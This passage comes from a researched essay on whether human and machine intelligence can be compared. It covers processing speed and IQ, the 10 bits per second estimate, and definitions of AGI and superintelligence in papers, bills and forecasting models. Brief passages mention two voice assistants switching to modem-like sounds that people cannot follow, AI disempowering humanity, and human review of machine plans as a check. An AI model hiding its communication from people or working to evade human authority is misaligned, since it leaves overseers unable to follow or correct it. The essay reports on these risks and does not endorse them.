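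Davis's objection does not apply to Chalmers's version, since programming is one skill and has measurable results. But Chalmers's version needs an explicit assumption that other abilities keep pace with programming ability, and MIRI lists as an open question whether they would instead lag far behind.

MIRI also defends the use of vague quantities. It imagines a Sumerian merchant, shortly after the invention of writing, who predicts that writing will make "society's knowledge level" rise faster and faster. He has no unit for knowledge and couldn't have forecast any particular discovery, but he would have been broadly right. A vague quantity is good enough for a prediction like this, but not for saying whether a change will take hours or decades, which is the part of Bostrom's case that Davis attacked.

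### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give the most developed recent version of the objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They call human thinking "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange". They expect it to be superhuman in some fields and worse than people in others, and to combine superhuman insight with errors few people would make even within one field. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy attributes this unevenness to how language models are made. Evolution shaped animals to survive among other animals, while developers train models to imitate text, collect rewards on set tasks and please users.

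Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any overall score for such a system is arbitrary, because it depends on how one divides and weights the tasks. "Model X" might give the system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be an equally plausible "Model Y" that gives a very different result.

This is a good argument against using a single number, but it doesn't undermine rankings that all the plausible models agree on. The two philosophers themselves write that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible metric.

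Chilson and Schwitzgebel caution against treating an AI system's failure on a test designed to trip it up as proof that it never understood anything. Critics have drawn that conclusion about image classifiers, because researchers can make them mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and others, which found that classifiers were responding consistently to features that are really in the pictures but invisible to people. Optical illusions fool people just as reliably, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

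High scores can mislead as well. MIRI quotes Bostrom's example of a future AI with an IQ of 6,455. Such an AI might be only a collection of tricks for solving test questions. MIRI also sees no obvious reason to expect any number to be as informative about AI as the general factor is about people.

Some of the weaknesses Chilson and Schwitzgebel list, such as trouble with counting, come from a discussion of chatbots as old as Llama 2, so newer chatbots may have overcome some of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages for as long as AI works differently from brains.

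That isn't much reassurance, because if AI never passes through a humanlike stage, people waiting for one as a warning will miss the arrival of something dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to human intelligence, and that an AI can be very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it doesn't match them all. He doesn't say which abilities would be enough.

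A commenter on the AGI Friday post expects that, because their abilities are uneven, even very skilled AIs will keep doing things that look incredibly dumb and harm their own plans. But an AI with enough control over its tasks could learn to avoid what it does badly, just as people learn to switch on the light before entering a dark room. A weakness therefore helps an opponent only if the opponent can find it and make the outcome depend on it. The commenter thinks an AI attempting something really big would run into some of its weaknesses anyway, so any catastrophe would look weirder than in the usual stories.

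### Realists and pluralists

Kelly allowed comparisons on one dimension at a time, as with the squirrel's memory. Some theorists reject even these. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, describe a spectrum of opinion from realism to pluralism. Realists hold that a single process underlies intelligence in every system, that science can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approximate it. Pluralists deny all of this and consider it a category error to rank different kinds of system.

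Desert ants illustrate the dispute. An ant finds its way home across featureless ground by keeping track of the distances and directions it has travelled, a method that would fail badly in a forest, where landmarks work better. Realists argue that ants and people both approximately solve the same problem, which is planning a path under uncertainty. Pluralists argue that "path planning" is only an observer's description, and that the ant and the person face different problems because they are different agents in different environments.

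Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if intelligence is whatever works in an agent's own environment, as the pluralist holds, then every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that relational properties would then be more useful, including how dangerous an agent is to other agents. But arguments about AI risk rely on that same comparison. Even if an ant and a person never face the same problem, two parties who both want control of the same power station do, and the result ranks them for that purpose.

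The classification also combines the idea that intelligence is real with the idea that it is one thing, though Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a person can hold one without the other. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence is real but deny that it is one thing. They and Pachocki therefore fit poorly into a scheme in which realists worry about superintelligence and pluralists worry about bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

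*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, 2026) criticizes the idea of "general" intelligence but keeps the word "superhuman". It argues that people only seem general to themselves because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but like all people he is bad at chess by the standard of computers. In place of AGI, the paper proposes aiming for a system that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. That goal makes sense only if people and machines can be compared at least task by task, and deciding which tasks are important brings back the problem of how to weight them.

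LeCun had argued publicly about this with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general with universal intelligence. He said a brain can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have little of any of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both sides may be right, but in a contest the outcome depends on those limits. With enough paper and patience, a person could work through Stockfish's program by hand and play exactly as well as it does, but they would run out of time before making a move.

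### Ordinary thinking with better equipment

A separate objection is only to the word "superintelligence", which suggests thoughts that people could never have. Those who raise it accept that machines will outperform people. They argue that the advantages usually cited for superintelligence (speed, memory, copying and instant sharing of knowledge) are better equipment for ordinary thinking, much as a crane does the same kind of lifting as a person but with far heavier loads. On this view, machines will surpass people in the rate and volume of their thinking but not in its quality, because people could reach the same results with more time or more helpers.

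In his review, Davis argues that if machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, then A can do anything B can, provided its users will wait ten times as long. "All that running faster does is to save you time," he concludes. MIRI replies that saving time is exactly the ability Bostrom worries about.

Suppose two rivals want to patent the same invention. One works it out in a week and the other in ten, by which time the patent is taken. Even Kelly writes that time, which the theory of computation ignores, often makes "a life-or-death difference" in practice.

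MIRI's own illustration is less convincing because it assumes a millionfold speedup, so it has the same gap between circuit speed and thinking speed as Harris's. A tenfold speedup was enough in the patent example. MIRI also admits that a discovery that requires a new particle accelerator has to wait until someone builds it, which would give people more time to keep watch.

A machine that wins because it has better equipment can still have outsmarted its opponents. Extra processors help a planner only by producing better plans, or the same plans sooner, unlike money, which can win an auction without any thought. Someone who has to respond before a deadline faces the same difficulty whether the machine is called smarter or better equipped.

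The difference does matter to someone designing a defence. If the machine's advantage is only equipment, its opponents can buy similar equipment or insist on delay. If no plan could take effect until people had studied it for ten weeks, the machine would lose much of the benefit of planning it in one week, at least if plans didn't arrive faster than people could read them. If the advantage is in the quality of its thinking, the extra weeks may achieve little, as they would for chimpanzees faced with algebra. Checking a plan is often easier than inventing it, so human review could probably cope with some difference in quality, though not one as wide as the gap between chimpanzees and people.

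## Processing speed and intelligence in people

If intelligence is information processing, people who process information faster should be more intelligent. Francis Galton looked for this link in the late nineteenth century by timing people's reactions, but his measurements were too rough and his statistical methods too limited to find it. Later researchers found a moderate link, but it is still unclear whether speed makes people more intelligent or merely tends to come with intelligence.

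### What an IQ score measures

Intelligence tests contain very different tasks, such as memorising digits, finding synonyms and assembling figures from pieces, but people who do well on almost any one of them tend to do well on the rest. Kovacs and Conway (2019) call this finding robust. Psychologists summarise it with a single statistical factor, the general factor or g. Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn write in *Is General Intelligence Little More Than the Speed of Higher-Order Processing?* (2017) that g typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variance (a measure of how much people differ) across mental tests.

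The rest of the variance comes from narrower abilities and from features specific to individual tests. *More than just 1 g* describes a widely used model in which processing speed and short-term memory are two of these narrower abilities. Either one process that affects every task or many separate processes that support one another could produce g. Kovacs and Conway also note that correlations between tests are weaker among people with high scores than among people with below-average scores, so ability is less general among high scorers.

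An IQ score expresses a person's rank in a population as a number. Test makers give the test to a large sample, set the average at 100 and usually set one standard deviation at 15 points. A score of 130 therefore means doing better than about 98% of people. In Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn's study, participants solved an average of 23.4 puzzles on one test, which corresponds to an IQ of 98.8. The researchers could not compute an IQ from a second test because they had no suitable adult sample to compare the participants' answers with.

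This is why "twice as intelligent" has no meaning on the IQ scale. A score of 140 is twice 70 only because test makers chose an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If they had chosen 500 and 100, the same two people would score about 767 and 300, a ratio of more than two and a half. The scale is also limited by the number of people available for comparison. An IQ of 200 would mean a rank of one in about 76 billion, and only about eight billion people are alive. The same limit applies when an AI's ability is expressed in human standard deviations.

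Unlike IQ, which ranks people, speed is an amount. A reaction that takes 250 milliseconds is twice as fast as one that takes 500. Studies of speed and IQ can therefore show whether faster people rank higher, but not whether doubling someone's speed would double anything else.

### How closely speed and intelligence go together

*Intelligence and speed of information-processing* (Sheppard and Vernon, 2008) is the largest summary of the evidence, covering 172 studies with 53,542 participants. The average correlation between speed and intelligence was 0.24, according to *Decomposing the relationship between mental speed and mental abilities* (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, 2015). (Researchers usually report it as negative, because a faster reaction takes less time. Here a positive number means that faster people score higher.) The two measures therefore share about 6% of their variance,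 which is the square of the correlation.

That figure is probably too low for the general population, because many of the studies tested students, whose scores are high and close together. An article in The Psychologist compares this to studying differences in extraversion by recruiting only very extraverted people.

In *The relationship between intelligence and reaction time varies with age*, Der and Deary (2017) tested 2,196 people from a representative study of the Glasgow area, aged about 30, 50 and 69. In a simple task, participants pressed a button whenever a zero appeared, and in a harder one, they pressed whichever of four buttons matched the digit shown. Within each age group, speed on the simple task correlated with intelligence at 0.27 to 0.32. On the four-button task, the correlation was 0.44 at age 30 and 0.53 at age 69, which means that speed accounted for 19% and 28% of the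 variance in intelligence at those ages.

Part of this link may come from the intelligence test itself. It had 65 questions and a ten-minute limit, so a quick person could attempt more of them.

Reaction times also include the time it takes to see a signal and move a finger. To isolate the processing in between, psychologists vary the number of possible signals. Choosing between two signals takes one bit of information (the answer to one yes-or-no question), choosing among four takes two bits, and choosing among eight takes three. Reaction time rises by a roughly constant amount with each bit, and a smaller increase per bit indicates faster processing. An early hypothesis was that this increase would correlate with IQ and that plain reaction time would not. Der and Deary report that in later work plain reaction times predicted test scores better than the increase per bit did. The measure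 closest to "bits per second" was therefore the weaker guide to intelligence, though it may also be noisier because researchers calculate it from differences between reaction times.

### Which stages of thought are faster

Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn looked in the brain for the source of the link between processing speed and intelligence. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 122 people aged 18 to 60 during three easy tasks, such as deciding whether a digit had been in a list just shown. They held two recording sessions about eight months apart and gave intelligence tests in between. The recordings show a series of peaks after each stimulus. The early peaks reflect seeing the stimulus, and the later ones reflect processes such as evaluating it and updating memory.

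Reaction speed correlated with g at 0.43, similar to the result in other studies. The later peaks came sooner in more intelligent people, with a correlation of 0.89, or about 80% of the variance in g. But the earliest peaks came slightly later in more intelligent people. If intelligent people simply had faster brains, as one computer chip is faster than another, they should have been faster at every stage.

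The 0.89 needs some caution because it estimates what the correlation would be without measurement error, so it is higher than any correlation between actual scores. A simpler statistical model gave 0.78. The researchers' measure of g also included a score for processing speed, so some correlation with speed was likely from the start. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues had noted in 2015 that a review of 23 earlier studies found no consistent link between the timing of these peaks and intelligence. The 2017 study attributes such results partly to unreliable measurement.

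Another line of research models choosing between two answers as gathering evidence until it is strong enough for one of them. The rate at which the evidence builds up is called the drift rate. Schubert and Frischkorn's *Neurocognitive Psychometrics of Intelligence* (2020) reviews several studies in which drift rates correlated with intelligence at between 0.60 and 0.90. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* (2026) combined drift rates from five tasks and found that they correlated with every other ability it measured, both when people first took the tests and when they retook them.

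Drift rate, however, reflects the quality of processing as well as its speed. A higher drift rate makes answers both quicker and more accurate, and someone who picks out more useful evidence will have a higher drift rate even if their neurons are no faster than anyone else's. This mix of speed and quality may be why drift rate predicts intelligence so much better than reaction time does.

### Making people faster

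These correlations don't show that speed causes intelligence. A third factor could produce both, and Schubert and Frischkorn suggest white matter, the bundles of nerve fibres that connect the brain's regions. Denser, better insulated fibres carry signals faster and may also form a better organised network. Sheppard and Vernon found that much of the link between speed and IQ has a genetic basis, which fits with a common cause but doesn't identify it.

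Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by changing people's speed and testing whether their intelligence changes too. Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues did this in *Faster, but not smarter* (2018), a double-blind experiment in which they gave participants nicotine through the skin in one condition and a placebo in the other. Nicotine shortened reaction times and made one of the later brain responses come sooner, but had no significant effect on intelligence test scores. The researchers concluded that the result contradicts theories in which greater speed causes greater intelligence.

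The evidence that nicotine affected intelligence scores is weaker than the study's title suggests. *Faster equals smarter?*, the conference version of the study, reports results from 47 people. Nicotine accounted for an estimated 8% of the variance in reaction times, 12% in the timing of the brain response and 5% in intelligence scores. If nicotine had no effect on intelligence scores, a difference at least that large would still turn up about 8% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

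A small real effect would also have been easy to miss. Suppose nicotine raised people's speed by 0.3 standard deviations and the whole 0.43 correlation between speed and g were causal. Intelligence would then rise by 0.13 standard deviations, or about two IQ points, which is hard to detect with 47 people. The experiment counts against a large and immediate effect of speed, but doesn't rule out a modest one.

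Other studies of nicotine disagree. *Smoking and Raven IQ* found that people scored significantly higher on a similar puzzle test when they had smoked than when they had not. But people know whether they have just smoked, which may affect their scores, and smokers may do worse than usual when they can't smoke. *Insights into Pharmacological Activities of Nicotine and 6-Hydroxy-L-nicotine* calls the findings on nicotine and cognition contradictory and describes an experiment on 22 occasional smokers that found no improvement in attention, memory or reasoning.

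Processing speed could still matter over years instead of hours. Schubert and Frischkorn cite studies that followed children and adolescents over time. Changes in white matter preceded changes in processing speed, which preceded gains in working memory and then in reasoning. Perhaps children who process information faster learn better ways of thinking, which an adult can't gain from a dose of nicotine. But these studies are also correlational, and training people to be faster doesn't seem to improve their performance on other tests.

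### Taking longer over hard problems

*Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) found a group of tasks on which more intelligent people are slower. It used data from 1,176 young adults who had taken several mental tests, including 24 visual puzzles of increasing difficulty with no time limit. People with higher g were faster on simple speed tests, as usual, but took longer to reach their correct answers on the puzzles. The correlation between g and solving time was 0.50.

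The test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so better solvers reached harder puzzles, which take longer. Schirner and colleagues ruled this out as the explanation for the longer times by comparing people on each puzzle separately. People with higher g gave correct answers sooner on the first eight puzzles but took longer on the other sixteen.

Lucky guesses may explain part of the difference. Someone who gives up on a hard puzzle and guesses will answer quickly and will sometimes be right. Weaker solvers probably guess more often.

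The researchers also built computer models of 650 participants' brains. When activity in different regions was less synchronised, the simulated decision circuits decided too early. With more synchrony, they gathered evidence for longer and made fewer mistakes. This shows how a brain could trade speed for accuracy, but the evidence from real people is weak. Average connectivity between brain regions, which the models link to synchrony, had a correlation of only 0.13 with solving time and practically zero with g.

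The time someone spends on a puzzle depends on how fast each step is and how many steps they take. A good solver may take each step faster than other people but take longer overall because they take many more steps, checking one possible rule and remembering it while testing the next. Schirner and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a link between speed and intelligence. But it does mean that good solvers use some of their time to do more processing, and someone who was only faster could lose the advantage by answering too soon.

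### Ten bits per second

These studies all compare people with one another. In absolute terms, people are slow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour proceeds at about 10 bits per second.

Their simplest calculation uses the game of twenty questions. One player thinks of something and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. A well-chosen question halves the remaining possibilities, which yields one bit of information. Twenty such questions can distinguish 2^20 things, or about a million. If the guesser wins routinely, the first player must have picked one thing out of about a million in the few seconds allowed. This is 20 bits in a few seconds, a rate of at most 10 bits per second.

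The estimate is rough because people think of elephants more often than of centrifugal governors, and a more predictable choice contains less information. Zheng and Meister therefore add activities that are easier to measure.

| Activity | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing English at 120 words a minute | 10 characters, at about 1 bit each | 1 second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
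| Memorising a random string of ones and zeros | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 5 |
| Memorising the order of a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 18 |

The typist's figure is low because English is predictable. A reader who has seen the start of a sentence can often guess the next letter, so each letter adds only about one bit of information. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they have to type random characters. The other three rows come from champions, so most people would be slower.

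The reaction times from Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn's study give a similar figure. In the first session, participants took an average of 316 milliseconds to react when they knew where a cross would appear, 383 when there were two possible places and 477 when there were four. That is about 81 milliseconds for each extra bit, or 12 bits per second.

The senses take in far more information than people act on. Zheng and Meister calculate that the light receptors of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. The revised version of *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) puts the ratio of sensory input to behavioral output at about 100 million and describes this gap as largely unexplained.

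### Objections to the estimate

The estimate leaves out what people do without thinking. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the finding "airtight" for conscious tasks, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Zheng and Meister deliberately count only differences that matter to the task, so how hard a typist strikes a key counts as noise. They also argue that much of the detail people believe they see is an illusion, since sharpness and colour fall off quickly away from the centre of gaze. That argument concerns perception, so it doesn't answer Sauerbrei's point about controlling a body.

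The result also depends on what one counts. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that, counting sounds, human speech carries about 39 bits per second in all 17 languages that researchers compared. Counting words gives about 13, according to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025). This threefold difference hardly matters next to a 100-million-fold gap, but it means that "10 bits per second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

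*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that all existing estimates come from people acting through their natural bodies and a fixed interface such as a keyboard. A brain implant might raise the rate. Zheng and Meister doubt it, because the blindfolded cube solvers spend about as long taking in the cube as turning it, so their hands don't seem to limit their speed.

A more basic limitation for the question of intelligence is that the estimate measures how much information a person's actions contain, not how much thinking went into them. A jury that deliberates for three days and returns a verdict of guilty or not guilty on a single charge has produced at most one bit. A gossip columnist typing at full speed produces far more bits per second than a judge deciding a hard case.

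Meister adds that people think one thing at a time. He told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if they could have a thousand thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second. A company that runs a thousand copies of an AI model already has something similar, which gives it an advantage in volume.

### Narrow bandwidth and rich models

Neil Lawrence, the computer scientist whose argument Genewein and colleagues discuss, thinks that slow communication has shaped human intelligence. In *Narrowing the Intelligence Gap*, a 2019 talk, he defines intelligence as using information to achieve goals with less of some resource, such as energy or time. By that definition, someone who needs less information to achieve the same goal isn't at a disadvantage.

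His bandwidth argument applies most directly to cooperation. Two people can exchange only a few words at a time, so each has to work out what the other knows, wants and will understand. A person with a good model of the listener can convey a lot in very few words.

Xie and Alanwar describe experiments that show this kind of compression. In one, pairs of people repeatedly referred to the same abstract figure. At first, one person called it "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front". After several rounds, "the ice skater" was enough, because the listener could supply the rest. People also overestimate how much understanding they share. Among 100 people, researchers found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings of a common noun such as "penguin", yet each person assumed that others meant the same thing.

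Machines can sometimes avoid the bottleneck. Xie and Alanwar describe a demonstration from early 2025 in which two voice assistants, talking in English, identified each other as AIs and switched to modem-like sounds that no person could follow.

These examples support the claim that narrow bandwidth makes good models useful, but they don't show that narrow bandwidth produces good models. Other animals communicate even less than people do, yet none has built up a shared vocabulary of tens of thousands of words, so a bottleneck can be at most part of the explanation. A mind can also benefit from a bottleneck that it hasn't gone through itself. People who are born blind learn what animals look like largely from language, and they agree with sighted people on most points apart from colour. Language models may learn from text in the same way.

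### Similar speeds, different results

Differences in speed between people are small compared with those assumed in arguments about AI. Among Der and Deary's thirty-year-olds, the average reaction time on the four-button task was 539 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 72. About 95% of them would fall between 395 and 683 milliseconds, so the slowest of that group would take less than twice as long as the fastest. We can't tell from correlations within that range what a hundredfold or thousandfold speedup would do.

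Even among people, greater speed doesn't always go with greater ability. On Der and Deary's simple task, the link between speed and test scores was weaker among high scorers than among low scorers, and hardly anyone could respond faster than just over 200 milliseconds. On the four-button task, the relationship was closer to a straight line.

If people work at roughly similar rates, large differences in what they achieve must come mostly from something other than speed. A physicist writing an important paper probably types no faster than a student copying out a recipe. They differ in which ten bits they produce each second, and that depends on knowledge, good methods and work done before the typing. Knowledge takes time to acquire, so a faster learner could have more of it at the same age.

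A machine with a very high rate can lack quality in the same way. The smaller finance model in *Exstill* produces around 80,000 bits per second, at about four characters per token and one bit per character. This is 8,000 times the human figure, but the model is less accurate than the larger one.

People also learn language from far fewer words than large language models do. By the age of 20, a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words, which Xie and Alanwar put at three to five orders of magnitude less than a large language model's training data. This comparison leaves out the head start people get from evolution, and the models learn about many more subjects than any person does. But a mind can evidently become intelligent while taking in information slowly, so long as it uses that information well.

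## Measuring machines against the spread of human ability

People's abilities vary so much that, even with an agreed list of tasks, whether a machine is smarter than humans depends on which humans it is compared with. A chess program that beats half of all adults would lose to nearly everyone in a chess club, and a program that beats the whole club might lose to a grandmaster. Every definition of AGI or superintelligence therefore needs a comparison group, and the groups in use range from one ordinary person to an entire research field.

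### From the median person to a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. They equate this with "Competent AGI", one of five levels in *Levels of AGI*, a paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and other Google DeepMind researchers. The two standards differ slightly, because *Levels of AGI* compares a system with skilled adults, meaning those who have the skill in question. The median adult can't read Japanese, so a system that recognised a handful of characters would beat the median person, but not the median skilled adult, who can read a Japanese newspaper.

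Competent AGI has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks. The next two levels require the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the top level, "superhuman", requires a system to outperform everyone.

Even the lower levels are more demanding than they sound, because nobody is a skilled adult in everything. A system that was only average as a lawyer, an accountant, a programmer and a translator of forty languages would have a wider range than any person. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system at expert level in every field, but not above it, would arguably be a kind of superintelligence.

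They reserve the word for a much stronger system, one that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that needs no more than about a tenth of the time. Twenty thousand such experts would put in 200,000 years of work, ten times the figure in Harris's example. The definition fixes the technology at 2010 because better tools make people more capable, which keeps raising the human standard. Without a cut-off, people could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and giving it the task.

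Nobody can run this comparison, because nobody has ever had tens of thousands of experts work together on one problem for a decade. The nearest substitute is a problem that experts have long failed to solve. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a statement about the limits of quantum speed-ups that specialists had failed to prove for more than a decade. Far fewer than ten thousand specialists had worked on it, but a result like this suggests that AI can approach the standard on single tasks in mathematics. Superintelligence in this sense requires meeting that standard on virtually all tasks, so AlphaGo, which only plays Go, doesn't qualify.

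### Definitions in petitions and bills

Political texts are less specific about the comparison group. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, concerns AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to the top level in *Levels of AGI* if "all humans" means each person separately, but beyond even the DeepMind standard if it means everyone working together. The Statement calls for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" on safety and strong public support. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted this passage in a draft bill on data centres.

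The wording of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill that has not become law, changed within weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems whose mental abilities "match or exceed" the human level in a wide variety of fields, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill they introduced on 23 September 2026 covers a system that exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). The Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), also uses "exceeds", not "matches".

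| Definition | Comparison group | Tasks | Result required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, Genewein and colleagues | Median person | Most cognitive tasks | Roughly equal |
| Competent, expert and virtuoso AGI, *Levels of AGI* | 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults | Wide range of non-physical tasks | At least equal |
| Superhuman level, *Levels of AGI* | Best individual | Wide range of non-physical tasks | Better |
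| Superintelligence, Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of experts, ten years, 2010 technology | Virtually all | Better, and about ten times faster |
| Statement on Superintelligence | "All humans" | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Significantly better |
| Ban Act, early summary | "Human", unspecified | A broad range | Equal or better |
| Ban Act, as introduced | "Human", unspecified | Most | Better |

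Changing "match" to "exceed" makes little difference if the comparison is with a median adult, because a system that matches that person will probably exceed them soon afterwards. It matters much more which human is used for the comparison. Genewein and colleagues consider current models superhuman in many respects already, so a court that took "human" to mean an ordinary adult might find that the bill covers products already on sale. If the court took it to mean the best specialist in each domain, it could be much longer before the bill covered any product.

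Other parts of the bill avoid the problem by not comparing AI with people. Stan reports that it would pause work on systems whose training took at least 10^25 operations, a quantity an inspector can count. But ability per operation keeps improving. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Genewein and colleagues cite, developers could match the performance of a system at the limit three years later with a twenty-seventh of the computing. The bill also bans six "precursor" traits, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, which the bill's sponsors have attributed to today's models.

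A last clause covers any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A British private member's bill uses only this type of test. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it targets AI that could seriously damage national security through its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". This is closer than any percentile to a test of whether a system can outsmart people, though it would also cover a system that succeeded through greater resources. Regulators can't safely wait for an attempt to find out whether a system has this capability.

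### Human variation as a unit of measurement

Some forecasters use the differences between people to measure how far above people a machine is. The most detailed scheme is in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model with five main milestones:

- An automated coder can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project.
- A superhuman AI researcher also matches the project's best human in research taste, so it can replace the researchers too.
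- A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of that best human by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher.
- A top-human-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

If the median professional is at 0 on a ruler and the best human at 1, superintelligence is at 3.

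To place an AI on a scale of human ability, AI Futures Project imagines drawing an unlimited number of people from the same process that produced the real group, for instance by sampling parallel Earths. It then takes the share of these people that the AI would beat and converts it into standard deviations (SDs) on a bell curve. In a group of researchers, for example, an AI that beats 84% of the imagined population is one SD above the median, and one that beats 99.9% is about 3.1 SDs above it.

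As with IQ, the result is only a rank expressed as a number. It would be the same whether the best researcher was slightly better than the second best or a hundred times better.

It also depends on the size of the group. The best of 100 people is typically around 2.3 SDs above the median, and the best of 1,000 around 3.1. Tripling these distances puts the superintelligent AI researcher at about 7 SDs in a company with 100 researchers and 9.3 in a company with 1,000. A company could therefore move the milestone further away by hiring more people of the same kind. AI Futures Project reduces this problem in its general definition of superintelligence by redefining "the median professional". The term there means what the median would be if everyone who took the SAT had trained for the job, rather than the median of the people who now do it.

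The first two milestones also limit how much of the project's computing power the AI may use, to 5% for the automated coder and 1% for the superhuman researcher. Many mediocre copies might together meet the coding standard, but numbers alone would not match the best researcher's choice of experiments. AI Futures Project describes its conversion from skill at AI research to general ability as very rough.

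### Research taste at nine standard deviations

Calculating the effects of superintelligence requires knowing how much more a system at a given position on this scale would achieve. The AI Futures model measures research taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment. Its default setting gives a researcher at the 99.9th percentile 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. The model also assumes that equal steps in standard deviations multiply taste by equal factors. A superintelligent AI researcher is three times as far above the median, in standard deviations, as the 99.9th-percentile researcher, so its taste is 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or about 50 times the median.

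No human data exist anywhere near nine SDs above the median. In a bell-shaped distribution, about one person in nine billion billion is at least that far above it, so finding one would take about a billion Earths with today's population. The support for equal factors comes from a survey with 12 respondents. Their answers implied that taste rises about as steeply from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. The ratio of the two slopes was 1.01 assuming 1,000 researchers and 0.95 assuming 100. That fits the model's curve within the human range, but the respondents can't have had experience of anyone beyond that range.

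A curve that adds 2.7 to a researcher's taste for each 3.1 SDs, instead of multiplying it by 3.7, fits the two ends of the human range equally well. The median researcher is still at 1 and the top one at 3.7, but the superintelligent researcher is at 9.1 instead of 50. The survey could have distinguished the curves at the 90th percentile, where the additive curve gives about 2.1 times the median and the multiplicative one about 1.7 times. Twelve people's impressions of their colleagues are weak evidence for choosing between them. The model flattens its curve as taste approaches an assumed limit, but nobody has measured that limit either.

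How much greater ability helps also depends on the task. The best player of noughts and crosses can only draw against an attentive child, and a player a hundred standard deviations above them both would draw too. AI research seems very different, since the best scientists at AI companies get far more from their experiments than the median ones do.

### Standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute

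Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used the same unit to ask what further progress would bring once AI matches the best people. He measures progress in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as a tenfold increase if it gives the same improvement as ten times more computing power. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, he guesses that a tenfold increase would give three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a gain in quality of about 1.2 SDs within a profession, which he describes as "a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". Developers could trade some of one gain for more of another.

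He expects effective compute to grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI takes over AI research completely. That is six tenfold increases, which together add 7.2 SDs. If the AIs start slightly below the best humans, they would finish about 6 SDs above them. The number of copies would also grow from 20,000 to about 20 million, and their speed from 50 to 200 times human speed.

The 1.2 comes mostly from test scores. Greenblatt converted the percentiles of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on exams for people into SDs. GPT-4 scored higher by 0.5 SDs on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on the two parts of the GRE (an entrance test for graduate school), 1.2 on the LSAT (for law school) and 1.9 on a calculus exam, an average of 1.2. It used 10 to 30 times more effective compute than GPT-3.5, so the average gain was 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase. The later OpenAI models o1-preview, o1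 and o3 each gained about 1 SD over the one before in competitive programming and on a school mathematics competition, and each probably used about ten times more effective compute for the relevant training.

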